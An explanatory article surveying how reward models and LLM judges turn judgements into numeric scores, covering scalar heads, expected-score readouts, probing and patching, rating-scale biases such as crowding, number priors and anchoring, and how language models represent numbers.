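# How reward models and LLM judges represent numeric scores

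## How does a model turn a judgement into a number?

Reward models and LLM judges are language models that score text. Given a question and a chatbot's reply, they return a number meant to reflect how good the reply is. Developers use these scores to rank models, choose training examples, and train chatbots by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher. Human raters did this work first and still do some of it, but they are slow and expensive, and models now do a large share of the grading in AI development.

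Reward models and LLM judges are both built on language models, but they produce scores differently, which affects what the scores measure. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each as a long vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In ordinary use, an output layer then turns the last layer's vector at the final token, which we call h, into a probability for every token that could come next. An LLM judge keeps this output layer, and a reward model replaces it with a much smaller one.

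### Reward models

The replacement is a scalar head, which computes the reward as

r = w·h + b

Here w is a learned list of weights, the same length as h. The head multiplies the two lists entry by entry, sums the products and adds a constant b. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives this as the typical design. *CRISP* (2026), a project on cultural propriety, uses exactly this design. Its developers put a randomly initialised head on two small Qwen3 models, read h at the last real token of the response, and let the score take any value. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard method discards the outputs at every earlier token. Information about a long answer can therefore affect the score only if it is in h at the last token.

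Nobody tells the model what that number should be. The training data are comparisons: for the same prompt, a person (or another model) preferred response A to response B. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, links such choices to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference r_A − r_B is called the margin. Training minimises the loss −log σ(margin), where A is the preferred response. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.693. A margin of 1 gives 73% and 0.313, and a margin of 3 gives 95% and 0.049.

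The strength of each training update is proportional to 1 − σ(margin), so it shrinks as the model scores the preferred response further above the rejected one. The update is stronger when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round (0.95 at a margin of −3) than when the two scores are equal (0.5 at a margin of 0). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* is therefore slightly off when it describes the update as largest when the two scores are close.

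The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the constant b cancels. Any amount added to the rewards of all responses to one prompt would also cancel. *OR Else* (2026) therefore notes that training does not determine where zero falls on the scale.

Some reward models change or add to this head. The one in *OR Else* uses a small two-layer network with about a million parameters, on top of a Llama model whose weights stay fixed. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) add a second linear head that outputs separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. They train that head by squared error against annotated ratings, so its scores follow the annotators' scale, unlike those of the plain Bradley-Terry head.

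### LLM judges

A language model can act as a judge with just a prompt and no added components. One prompt used in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) lists the criteria (relevance, accuracy, safety and so on), shows a user's prompt and one response, and requires exactly one integer from 0 to 10. Another describes what each score means and requires written feedback before the rating.

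When a judge gives a rating, its output layer assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Most of these tokens are irrelevant to the rating, so Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, take only the values for the tokens "1" to "5" and rescale them to sum to one. Researchers must then choose how to turn this distribution over ratings into a score.

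Suppose a judge rates two answers, X and Y, and produces these distributions:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely rating | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4 | 3.91 |
| Answer Y | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.25 |

The simplest method is to sample one rating at random according to the model's probabilities, as a chatbot does when it writes. With one draw for each answer, Y scores higher 42% of the time, X scores higher 19% of the time, and they tie 39% of the time. Sampled ratings vary considerably in practice. When Girrbach and colleagues drew ten ratings per response from each of twelve judges, the most consistent judges matched their own most common rating 70 to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40 to 50%.

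Taking the most likely rating removes the randomness, but it also gives X and Y the same score, even though the judge put twice as much probability on a 5 for Y as for X. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes the general problem that this rule maps different distributions to the same score.

The expected score preserves the difference between X and Y. It is the average of the ratings, each weighted by its probability. For X it is 0.02×1 + 0.05×2 + 0.13×3 + 0.60×4 + 0.20×5 = 3.91, and for Y the same calculation gives 4.25. Some pipelines round the expected score to the nearest integer, as Haldar and colleagues do for their judges' reported scores, and this would make X and Y tie at 4 again.

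The fourth reading can't be calculated from the table above because it requires a different question. The model is asked whether the response is good, yes or no, and the score is the probability of "yes".

The expected score contains useful information that the most likely rating leaves out, and this is clearest when two responses tie on that rating. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four judges on two sets of responses that people had already compared. The expected score picked the human favourite more accurately than the most likely rating in 92 of 120 cases. On a nine-point scale, Llama-3.1-8B gave both responses the same most likely rating in 35% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 17%. In those tied pairs, the expected score still favoured the right response 69% and 72% of the time, respectively, compared with 50% by chance.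 The judges were models from 2024, but *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also finds that scores computed from the distribution usually beat a single decoded rating.

The expected score does not always improve accuracy. Girrbach and colleagues found that, on average over ten sets of comparisons, it raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 76% to 80%, relative to an ordinary ten-point rating, but lowered Qwen3 32B's from 75% to 57%. They attribute the drop to poorly calibrated output probabilities. Tokenisation may also contribute, because Qwen models split numbers into single digits. A "10" therefore begins with the same token as a "1", and an average over first tokens can treat the best rating as nearly the worst. Using the probability of "yes" as the score gave Qwen3 32B an accuracy of 80%, but this method is weaker at grading. Most of the values are close to 0 or 1, and for every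 judge in the comparison they followed graded human or GPT-4 ratings less closely, on average, than ordinary ten-point ratings did.

The prompt also changes the distribution over ratings. When Wang and colleagues asked for a brief explanation before the rating, the probabilities became more concentrated. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's average spread fell from 0.103 to 0.039, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The rating follows from the single line of argument the judge has already written. The expected score is then close to the most likely rating and adds little information.

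The methods above are for pointwise judging, in which the judge receives one response at a time. In pairwise judging it receives two responses together and either scores both or outputs the label of the better one, "A" or "B". The label also has a probability, so the same choice of readings applies. The order of the responses can affect the result, so Wang and colleagues run each pair in both orders and average the results. GPT-4o did better choosing between two responses than rating them separately (90.5% against 88.0% on RewardBench), while the smaller judges often did better with separate ratings. A pairwise judge compares responses when it is used, whereas a reward model compares them only in training and then scores each response separately.

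### Tools for looking inside

Everything discussed so far is an output of the model. To find out what produces these outputs, researchers study the activations, the vectors a model computes as it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods, a few of which are relevant here.

Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. At any depth, this vector equals the input token's vector plus everything the layers have added so far. The h that a reward head reads is the end of this stream. Because the head is linear, the reward splits into a sum of contributions from individual components if we treat the final rescaling step as fixed.

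A probe is a simple model that researchers train on frozen activations to test whether those activations contain a given piece of information, such as whether a response includes a factual error. A linear probe has the same formula as a reward head. The reward model in *OR Else*, which keeps its Llama model frozen, is a small probe whose output serves as the score. Nothing in the model depends on an ordinary probe.

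A single entry in an activation vector rarely has one clear meaning, because models seem to represent more concepts in a vector than it has entries. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the vector as a few active features from a large dictionary. Haldar and colleagues, for instance, rewrite the 5,376 entries of a Gemma 3 judge's activations as 16,384 features, almost all of which are zero for any one summary. The features only approximate the original vector, and researchers still have to work out what each one responds to.

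The remaining tools interfere with the computation:

- Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations, h + αv, with α setting the strength.
- Ablation removes something. It can switch off a component or subtract the part of h that lies along a direction.
- Patching copies activations from another run. One might run a judge on a good summary and a bad one, copy a middle-layer vector from the first run into the second, and see whether the bad summary's rating rises.

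### Decoding, influence and use

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) distinguishes three easily confused claims: that information can be decoded from a judge's activations, that changing the activations changes the score, and that the judge used the information to form its score.

Suppose a probe on a judge's middle layers detects factual errors in 90% of the responses that contain them, and steering along the probe's direction lowers the rating from 4 to 2. Without steering, the judge could still be marking those responses down because they are short.

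A probe alone supports only the first claim, since neither training nor testing it involves the judge's output. The information it finds may be left over from earlier processing, with no later layer using it. In experiments on a small network with artificial data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes recovered a property well above chance even when it varied at random and was irrelevant to the network's task. The probe may also detect something correlated with the property, as length often is with quality. A flexible enough probe can also learn the task by itself. The usual check for this is to compare the probe's performance on the real labels with its performance when trained on random ones, but this doesn't test whether the model needs the information.

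In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features most aligned with a probe are also the ones that most affect a model's answer. They used a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model, instructed to deceive, answered True or False to factual statements. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. The top of the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with about 6% for equally large sets that ranked high only on probe alignment and about 1% for random sets. This is one model on a task much narrower than grading an essay, but it shows that the features most aligned with a probe can differ greatly from those that most affect the answer.

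A model can also use information that a probe fails to read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, some middle-layer vectors drove the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them. The probe could easily read the count from last-layer vectors, but these had no effect on the answer. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a judge lacks the information the probe was trained to find.

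Interventions establish the second claim, but they have their own complications. A large steering push can create a state that never occurs in normal operation, and the score may then change through a pathway the judge does not ordinarily use. Ablation can damage neighbouring information as well as its target. If the score does not change after an ablation, the judge may have used a backup copy elsewhere in the model.

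Researchers disagree about how much more evidence the third claim, use, needs. Barez and colleagues accept a patching result. They conclude that the model uses the information there if the output shifts towards the property when only the part of the activations that the probe reads is copied from one run to another. Mukherjee and Sitaram, who probed, patched, ablated and steered dozens of judges, are stricter. They claim decodability and causal influence, and list use as not shown. The stricter standard seems safer for judges. A patch shows how a vector can change a score, but a judge that could respond to factual errors may still be responding to something else on most of the responses it grades.

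## Why do judges reuse a few scores, and what shifts their scale?

LLM judges tend to use only a small part of the scale in the prompt, so many responses get the same score. Girrbach and colleagues measured this with 5,000 prompts, each with one response GPT-4 preferred and one it rejected. Twelve judges rated every response separately. On a ten-point scale, the preferred responses often averaged above 8. The rejected ones scored only slightly lower, and two judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave them an average between 7 and 8.

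A rejected response is only the worse of two and may deserve a 7, so a high average for rejected responses is not an error in itself. The problem is that the judge often gives both responses the same score. Girrbach and colleagues measure these ties as the gap between strict agreement, the share of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher, and lenient agreement, which also includes tied pairs. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B had 50.1% strict and 92.6% lenient agreement, so it tied 42.5% of the pairs and ranked 7.4% the wrong way round. InternLM2.5 20B tied 69%.

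A ten-point scale produces fewer ties but more wrong rankings. Llama's ties fell to 27.1%, while its wrong rankings rose to 11.7%. InternLM's ties fell by half, to 33.8%, while its wrong rankings rose from 14.1% to 31.9%. If we settle each tie with a coin flip, Llama's accuracy rises from 71.4% to 74.8% on the longer scale, and InternLM's stays at about 51%. For the other ten judges, the longer scale changes accuracy by about two percentage points at most. The extra distinctions most judges make on a ten-point scale are therefore right little more often than a coin flip.

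Crowding also makes rankings more sensitive to variation between repeated ratings of the same response. When nearly all scores lie between 7 and 9, a one-point change can reverse a ranking. Averaging several ratings makes the score more stable, but *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that it did not make scores more accurate, because it doesn't correct for how harsh or lenient each judge is. Two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Moving to a newer version within the same model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale.

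### Crowding at the top and in the middle

On some tasks, judges' scores cluster towards the middle of the scale instead. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, 2026) tested four models on the Clock Drawing Test, which clinicians use to screen for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock, and a rater scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The 597 drawings included about 100 at each score, so a good rater would have used all six scores about equally often. GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of drawings. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of those with a human score of 5.

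Any imperfect rater will make some errors towards the middle of a scale, because an error at either end can only go that way. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with a smaller vision model they had trained on scored clock drawings. The trained model erred towards the middle on 25.6% of drawings and GPT-5 on 34.0%, so only the difference of about eight percentage points needs another explanation.

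Zhang, Elluri and colleagues suggest that the models avoid extreme ratings. They point out that GPT-5 could give a 5, since it gave one to 26 drawings that humans scored 4. But it gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that humans scored 5. Since it gave top marks to the 4s at least as often as to the 5s, it may be unable to tell them apart. Avoidance is a better explanation at the bottom of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that humans scored 0 and to only two of those they scored 1, so it could detect a difference but reserved the 0 for the worst drawings.

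Thirty scored examples, five for each score, helped mainly with the highest score. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 22% to 52% on the 5s and from 35% to 41% on the 0s. The researchers also removed the medical wording from the prompt, in case it was making the model cautious, but accuracy on the 5s fell to 5%.

The pattern also depends on the model. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) compared human ratings of videos with ratings from two models. Qwen's ratings clustered near the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.82 against 1.43 for people. Gemini's ratings averaged 2.66 against 3.51 for people, but they followed the human ranking more closely than Qwen's did. In *MAGIC* (2025), an essay-scoring project, Gemma 3 12B's scores stayed near the middle while human graders used the full range. The clustering was even more extreme in *A Two-Phase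 Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), where Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half-point steps. It gave all 15 essays in one comparison either 3.5 or 7.5, although its written comments were coherent legal analyses.

Girrbach and colleagues think that judges are generous because most responses look strong when there is nothing to compare them with. A vague scale may add to this, since "rate this from 1 to 5" doesn't define a 3. *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this second explanation on 240 AI-generated videos. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was given explicit criteria, the standard deviation of its expected scores rose from 0.26 to 0.47. Much of this benefit disappeared when the model wrote its ratings as text. Their standard deviation rose only from 0.20 to 0.28, and two-thirds of the pairs still tied.

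Zhang, Elluri and colleagues suggest that judges' scores crowd in the middle because human raters avoid extremes and models learn the habit from training on human preferences. They did not test this explanation. Uncertainty would also cause the crowding, because an unsure rater keeps the average error small by staying near the middle.

### Preferred numbers

Models also produce some numbers more often than others, whatever they are rating. This number prior is easiest to see on long or unusual scales. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored 15,406 responses from 0 to 100. Each judge used at most 37 of the 101 possible scores, and between 75% and 99.6% of the scores were multiples of five.

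In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate the same answers on thirteen ranges, then ran further tests on odd ranges such as 6.2 to 7.2. They converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. On a range from 0 to 5, the judge gave the maximum 79% of the time. On the range from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which it gave 58% of the time. That converts to 80, so an answer that would get full marks on the ordinary scale can lose 20 points. The range from 1.3 to 2.04 lowered scores much less, because the judge often chose 2.0, which converts to 95.

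An extra instruction can partly correct this. Kim and colleagues told the judge to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent answer. On a set of maths problems, the share of answers whose score moved by more than 10 points between the 0 to 5 and 6.2 to 7.2 ranges fell from 65% to 3%. On Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended questions, the share fell only from 97% to 72%.

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure number priors directly. They ask the model for a random number from the rating scale, using ten differently worded prompts, and average the probabilities that it gives to each number y. They call the result P_random(y). A model without preferences would give every number the same probability, U(y). The correction for each number is

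B(y) = log U(y) − log P_random(y)

This is negative for numbers that the model overuses and positive for those it underuses. When the model later acts as a judge, the corrected probability of each rating is

P̃(y) = softmax(l(y) + λB(y))

Here l(y) is the raw value that the output layer computes for rating y, softmax turns these values into probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Asato and colleagues choose λ between 0.1 and 1 using examples with human scores. In effect, the formula divides each rating's probability by P_random(y) raised to the power λ, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

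Answer X from the earlier table had probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.13, 0.60 and 0.20 for ratings 1 to 5. Suppose that the judge, when asked for a random number, picks these ratings 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 15% of the time. Correcting at full strength (λ = 1) lowers the probability of a 4 from 0.60 to 0.29 and raises that of a 5 from 0.20 to 0.33, so 5 becomes the most likely rating. The expected score still falls from 3.91 to 3.63, because the full correction can also greatly increase very small probabilities, here raising that of a 1 from 0.02 to 0.10.

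Asato and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found that the models preferred different numbers. Llama and Prometheus favoured the highest numbers, Gemma favoured both ends of the scale, and Qwen and Mistral often favoured 1. These preferences changed when the researchers put the rating task's instructions before the request for a random number, and the correction usually worked better with those instructions included.

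The gains varied by task and model. When the models judged how similar two sentences were, the average rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.62 to 0.72. Most of that came from Llama, which went from 0.07 to 0.47, while the other four models gained about 0.02 on average. For summaries, the average rose from 0.34 to 0.38. For the helpfulness of chatbot responses, it hardly changed. Most of the models gave nearly everything a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, but they did not favour 3 when picking numbers at random, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. A judge can therefore overuse a score without having a general bias towards that number.

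LLM judges' preference for certain scores may come partly from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after this training and found that the bias was weaker or absent before it. Changing the score range in the prompt reduced the bias and improved accuracy.

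### How long should the scale be?

Gondara and colleagues also had their three judges score the same responses on shorter scales. Each judge always output its most likely score, and the table gives the range across the judges.

| Scale | Chance that two random responses tie | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Top choice matches GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 77–78% | 48–51% |
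| 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 40–47% | 54–62% |

The chance of a tie shows how many scores a judge effectively uses. For example, ten scores used equally often would produce ties 10% of the time. By this measure, the judges effectively used 7 to 10 scores on the 0 to 100 scale and 3 to 4 on the five-point scale. The longer scale had twenty times as many steps but was only two to three times as fine in practice, which was still enough to improve the choice of the best response. Picking at random would have matched GPT-4 36% of the time.

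Some statistics stay high even when ties make it hard to identify the best response. Suppose the right order of three responses is A, B, C, and a judge accepts A and B and rejects C. Kendall's tau-b, a common measure of agreement between rankings that adjusts for ties, is 0.82. But someone who uses these scores to find the best response will pick A only half the time. Accept-or-reject scoring had the highest tau-b of any format for two of the three judges, even though it was among the worst at finding the top response.

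The results differ when the aim is to match human scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six LLM judges rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The two groups' average scores agreed best on 0–5 and worst on 0–10. The length of the scale alone can't explain this, since 0–100 did better than 0–10 and raters could use fractions on every scale. The best scale also varied with the task. The same judge's scores were inconsistent across the three scales for open-ended writing but fairly consistent for tasks with clearer criteria.

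Judges also tend to agree more often on short scales, partly because a longer scale gives them more ways to differ by a single step. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots use long-term memories, had three judges rate 30 samples on scales of different lengths. All three gave the same score 40% of the time on a five-point scale and 13% of the time on a ten-point one. But the spread between their scores, as a fraction of the scale, rose only from 0.073 to 0.088.

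A finer scale is therefore better for picking the best of several responses, while 0–5 seems a reasonable default for scores that people will read as grades. The choice of scale matters less when the developer can read the expected score, because expected scores rarely tie exactly, even on a short scale.

### Rubrics, labels and direction

Changing how the prompt describes the scale can shift scores even when the scale's meaning stays the same. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five judges rate responses with a rubric that described scores 1 to 5 in ascending order. They changed one element at a time and counted how many scores changed. When they listed the descriptions from 5 down to 1, GPT-4o changed 20 to 24% of its scores, depending on the dataset, and Qwen3-8B changed up to 46%. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed 18 to 20%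 of GPT-4o's scores, and replacing them with Roman numerals changed 16 to 23%. Most of these changes were by one point.

A reference answer labelled with a score of 5 had a larger effect, changing 35 to 49% of scores across the judges and datasets. This need not be a bias, since the reference shows the judge what a good response contains, and scores followed human ratings more closely with it. Reference answers labelled 1 to 4 were more of a problem, because three of the judges then tended to give the response a score similar to the reference's, regardless of the response's quality.

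The figures for rubric order and labels are hard to interpret alone, because a judge may change its score when nothing in the prompt has changed. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, included a control for this. They had seven judges rate responses with an ordinary rubric, with a reversed one in which 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and then with the ordinary one again. Subtracting each reversed score from 6 puts it back on the usual five-point scale. They then compared two figures:

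- Flip agreement is the share of responses that got the same score under the ordinary and reversed rubrics.
- Floor agreement is the share that got the same score in both runs with the ordinary rubric.

The gap between how often a judge repeats its own scores and its flip agreement estimates the effect of the reversal. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 had almost the same flip agreement, 81% and 82%. But Gemma repeated its own scores 98% of the time and GPT-5.4 86%, so the gap was 17 points for Gemma and 4 for GPT-5.4. For GPT-4o-mini it was 25. The gap was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark.

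Floor agreement was as low as 64%, even though the judges always chose their most likely token. Some of the changes that Li, Dou and colleagues counted must therefore come from ordinary instability. GPT-4o's change rate of about 20% could reflect a modest effect of rubric order or almost none.

Confusion over the unusual reversed scale is unlikely to fully explain why GPT-4o-mini's scores changed, because it scored almost as consistently with the reversed rubric as with the ordinary one. In a further test on part of the summaries, it repeated its scores 90% of the time with the ordinary rubric and 87% with the reversed one, but scores from the two rubrics agreed only 65% of the time.

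The direction of the scale can also change which system ranks first, as it did for two of the seven judges on BiGGen Bench, a test of varied language tasks. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the ordinary score with the reversed-scale score, after converting the latter back to the ordinary scale. This brought scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, usually by a small amount. Averaging any two ratings removes some noise, so the reversal may not explain all of the improvement.

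### Earlier scores

Anchoring is the pull that a recently seen number has on a person's judgment. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. An LLM judge can encounter an anchor when it scores a revised answer and the prompt still contains the previous score.

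Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this with eight judges and 20 texts of moderate to good quality. The scale ran from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. Each judge rated every text under three conditions:

- The prompt said nothing about earlier attempts.
- The prompt said that the text was a revision.
- The prompt said that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score.

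The text was identical each time, and the earlier score was a random number between 0 and just under 4.

Seven of the eight judges gave lower average ratings when the prompt included an earlier score than when it mentioned no earlier attempts. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect. The share of ratings at or above the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

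The drop was much smaller for code review (0.05 on average) than for summaries, creative writing and factual answers (0.28 to 0.34). Other experiments show a similar difference between tasks. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversing the scale usually had the least effect on ratings of a summary's factual consistency, which a judge can check against the source. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, changing the range moved 12% of scores by more than 10 points on tasks with checkable answers and 20% on more open-ended ones. Judges seem to keep a steadier scale when they have something to check a response against. There are exceptions, such as safety ratings, which were among the most sensitive to reversal despite fairly explicit criteria.

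It is less clear whether the judges were anchoring in the psychologists' sense, in which a higher number leads to a higher estimate. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average rating was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with an earlier score. Whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. But on a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the same model's rating by about 0.27. The judges may therefore be both penalising a text for having failed before and moving their ratings towards the earlier score. All the earlier scores were below the pass mark, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high one would raise ratings.

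The judges' use of the earlier score was arguably reasonable. The prompt didn't indicate that the score was random, and a teacher who knows that a colleague failed an essay has a reason to look harder for faults. Kapetanovic and colleagues accept that earlier scores can help human raters whose own ratings are noisy, but they argue that the judges' task is to rate the current text afresh and that the system treats this rating as independent. If the new rating depends on the old one, agreement between the two is weaker evidence about the text than it appears, and an unfairly low score is harder to correct.

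The objection is also weaker when the prompt tells the judge to ignore the earlier score. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on one summary. The size of the earlier score no longer mattered, but the average rating still fell by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the instruction. Asking the model to analyse each criterion before scoring increased the drop to 0.63 points.

Another test used marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories by whether the messages broke the rules. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it saw only the message, but 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label. On another 219 messages, showing it a deliberately wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. Here the warning prevented the drop, and accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label.

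These tests used only wrong labels, so they measure the harm of deferring to a bad label but not any benefit of deferring to a good one. A judge that sees mostly correct labels might become more accurate overall, but it would still be a poor check on the earlier rater because it would be likely to repeat the mistakes a second rating is supposed to catch.

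## How do language models represent the size of a number?

LLM judges use the numbers on a scale unevenly, possibly because of how language models represent numbers in general. If the activations for 4 and 5 are closer together than those for 1 and 2, a judge might distinguish less sharply between good responses than between bad ones. Researchers disagree about the form number representations take, and have mostly studied them in models that read, compare or add numbers rather than in models that grade responses.

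### Lines, circles and a helix

One account is that models place numbers on a line compressed like a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios take up equal distances, so 1 is as far from 10 as 100 is from 1,000. Psychologists use such a line to explain why people compare 1 and 2 faster than 8 and 9. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for such a line in six models. They recorded the activations just before a model repeated a number from its prompt, found the direction along which these varied most, and measured the gaps between successive powers of ten along it. An evenly spaced line would have a growth factor of 10, meaning each gap is ten times the one before, and a logarithmic line would have a factor of 1. The measured factors were between 0.54 and 1.33, but Llama 3.1 8B put the numbers only loosely in order.

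AlQuabeh and colleagues then searched for the direction that best predicts the number, and concluded that this method does not show the compression. But in five of the six models, the growth factor was still between 1.15 and 4.65, well short of the ten that even spacing would give. Most of these lines were less compressed than a logarithmic one.

A second account is that a linear probe can read a number's value directly. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, attributes this view to Zhu, Dai and Sui (2025), who used such probes. Cacioli also describes a third account, by Levy and Geva (2025), in which each digit has its own circular code. For 742, one circle would record the 7, another the 4 and another the 2, with 9 next to 0 on each circle. This code identifies the digits precisely, but no single quantity in it gives the size of the number.

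Whether a model develops circular representations of numbers depends on its training. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) used a probe to test for a circle with ten positions, one for each possible last digit. The probe placed 84% of test numbers correctly in a model trained on nine-digit addition, but 11%, about chance, in a model trained on three-digit addition.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine a line with circles to form a generalised helix. They model the activations for a number a as

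h(a) = C·B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, which they fit to the data, places these nine values in the residual stream. The first value, a, gives the overall size. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle that the numbers go round once every T steps. Period 2 separates odd from even, period 10 gives the last digit, period 5 gives the position within each run of five, and period 100 gives the position within each hundred. The numbers 37 and 47 have the same positions on the three smaller circles, so only the line and the largest circle separate them.

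The circles are useful for addition because a model can add by rotating, like moving a clock hand forward. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one sum, patched in the activations of one number from another sum, and measured how much the raw output value of the other sum's answer rose. It rose by 8.34 with the original activations, 7.21 with the helix approximation, 6.83 with the circles alone, and 3.09 with a polynomial curve. The helix worked less well than a generic compression of the activations for integer division, multiplication by 1.5, and a simple equation, so the model's representation of numbers seems to have some structure that the helix leaves out.

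Circular representations also preserve exact values. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover the numbers 0 to 999 from the vectors that models first use to represent them. A probe based on sine and cosine waves recovered the exact number more often than linear or logarithmic probes, except in OLMo 2 32B. That model lacks a clear wave pattern but still gets more than 99% of additions and subtractions right.

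Grading is arguably closer to comparing than to adding, and comparison seems to rely on the line. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for the larger of two two-digit numbers. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, copies the first number to the second number's position. The residual stream there then contains

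x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are two nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ convert each number to a position along its direction. Twelve neurons in the next two processing steps compare the numbers, first within limited ranges and then over the whole range. Patching activations from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10 made the model answer 3. The patch had transferred the result that the first number was larger, rather than the number 60. Hindupur and colleagues show that these directions are enough to change the answer, but not that the model needs them.

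The formula also shows that the linear and logarithmic accounts are compatible, because numbers can lie along a single straight direction while f rises steeply for small numbers and slowly for large ones. The accounts seem largely to describe different parts or properties of the same vector, and which of these matters depends on the task.

### Testing the logarithmic line

Cacioli compared the linear and logarithmic accounts using methods from psychophysics, the study of how perceived size relates to physical size. The main test used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in sentences such as "The number 20 is a quantity". Cacioli averaged each number's activations over five sentences, then measured the Euclidean distance (the straight-line distance between two vectors) and the cosine distance (which depends only on the angle between them) for every pair of numbers.

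The next step was to see which formula best predicted these distances:

- Linear: d = a + b|n₁ − n₂|
- Logarithmic: d = a + b|log n₁ − log n₂|
- Power law: d = a + b|n₁^β − n₂^β|

Cacioli did this for numbers, durations and physical distances in 16 layers each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, 96 cases in all. The logarithmic formula fitted better than the linear one in every case, on both distance measures. For numbers in Llama's best layers, the logarithmic formula explained 83 to 88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14 to 32% for the linear formula. In some layers, the power law fitted durations even better than the logarithmic formula did. For numbers, the best-fitting exponent was about 0.01, which makes the power law almost identical to a logarithm.

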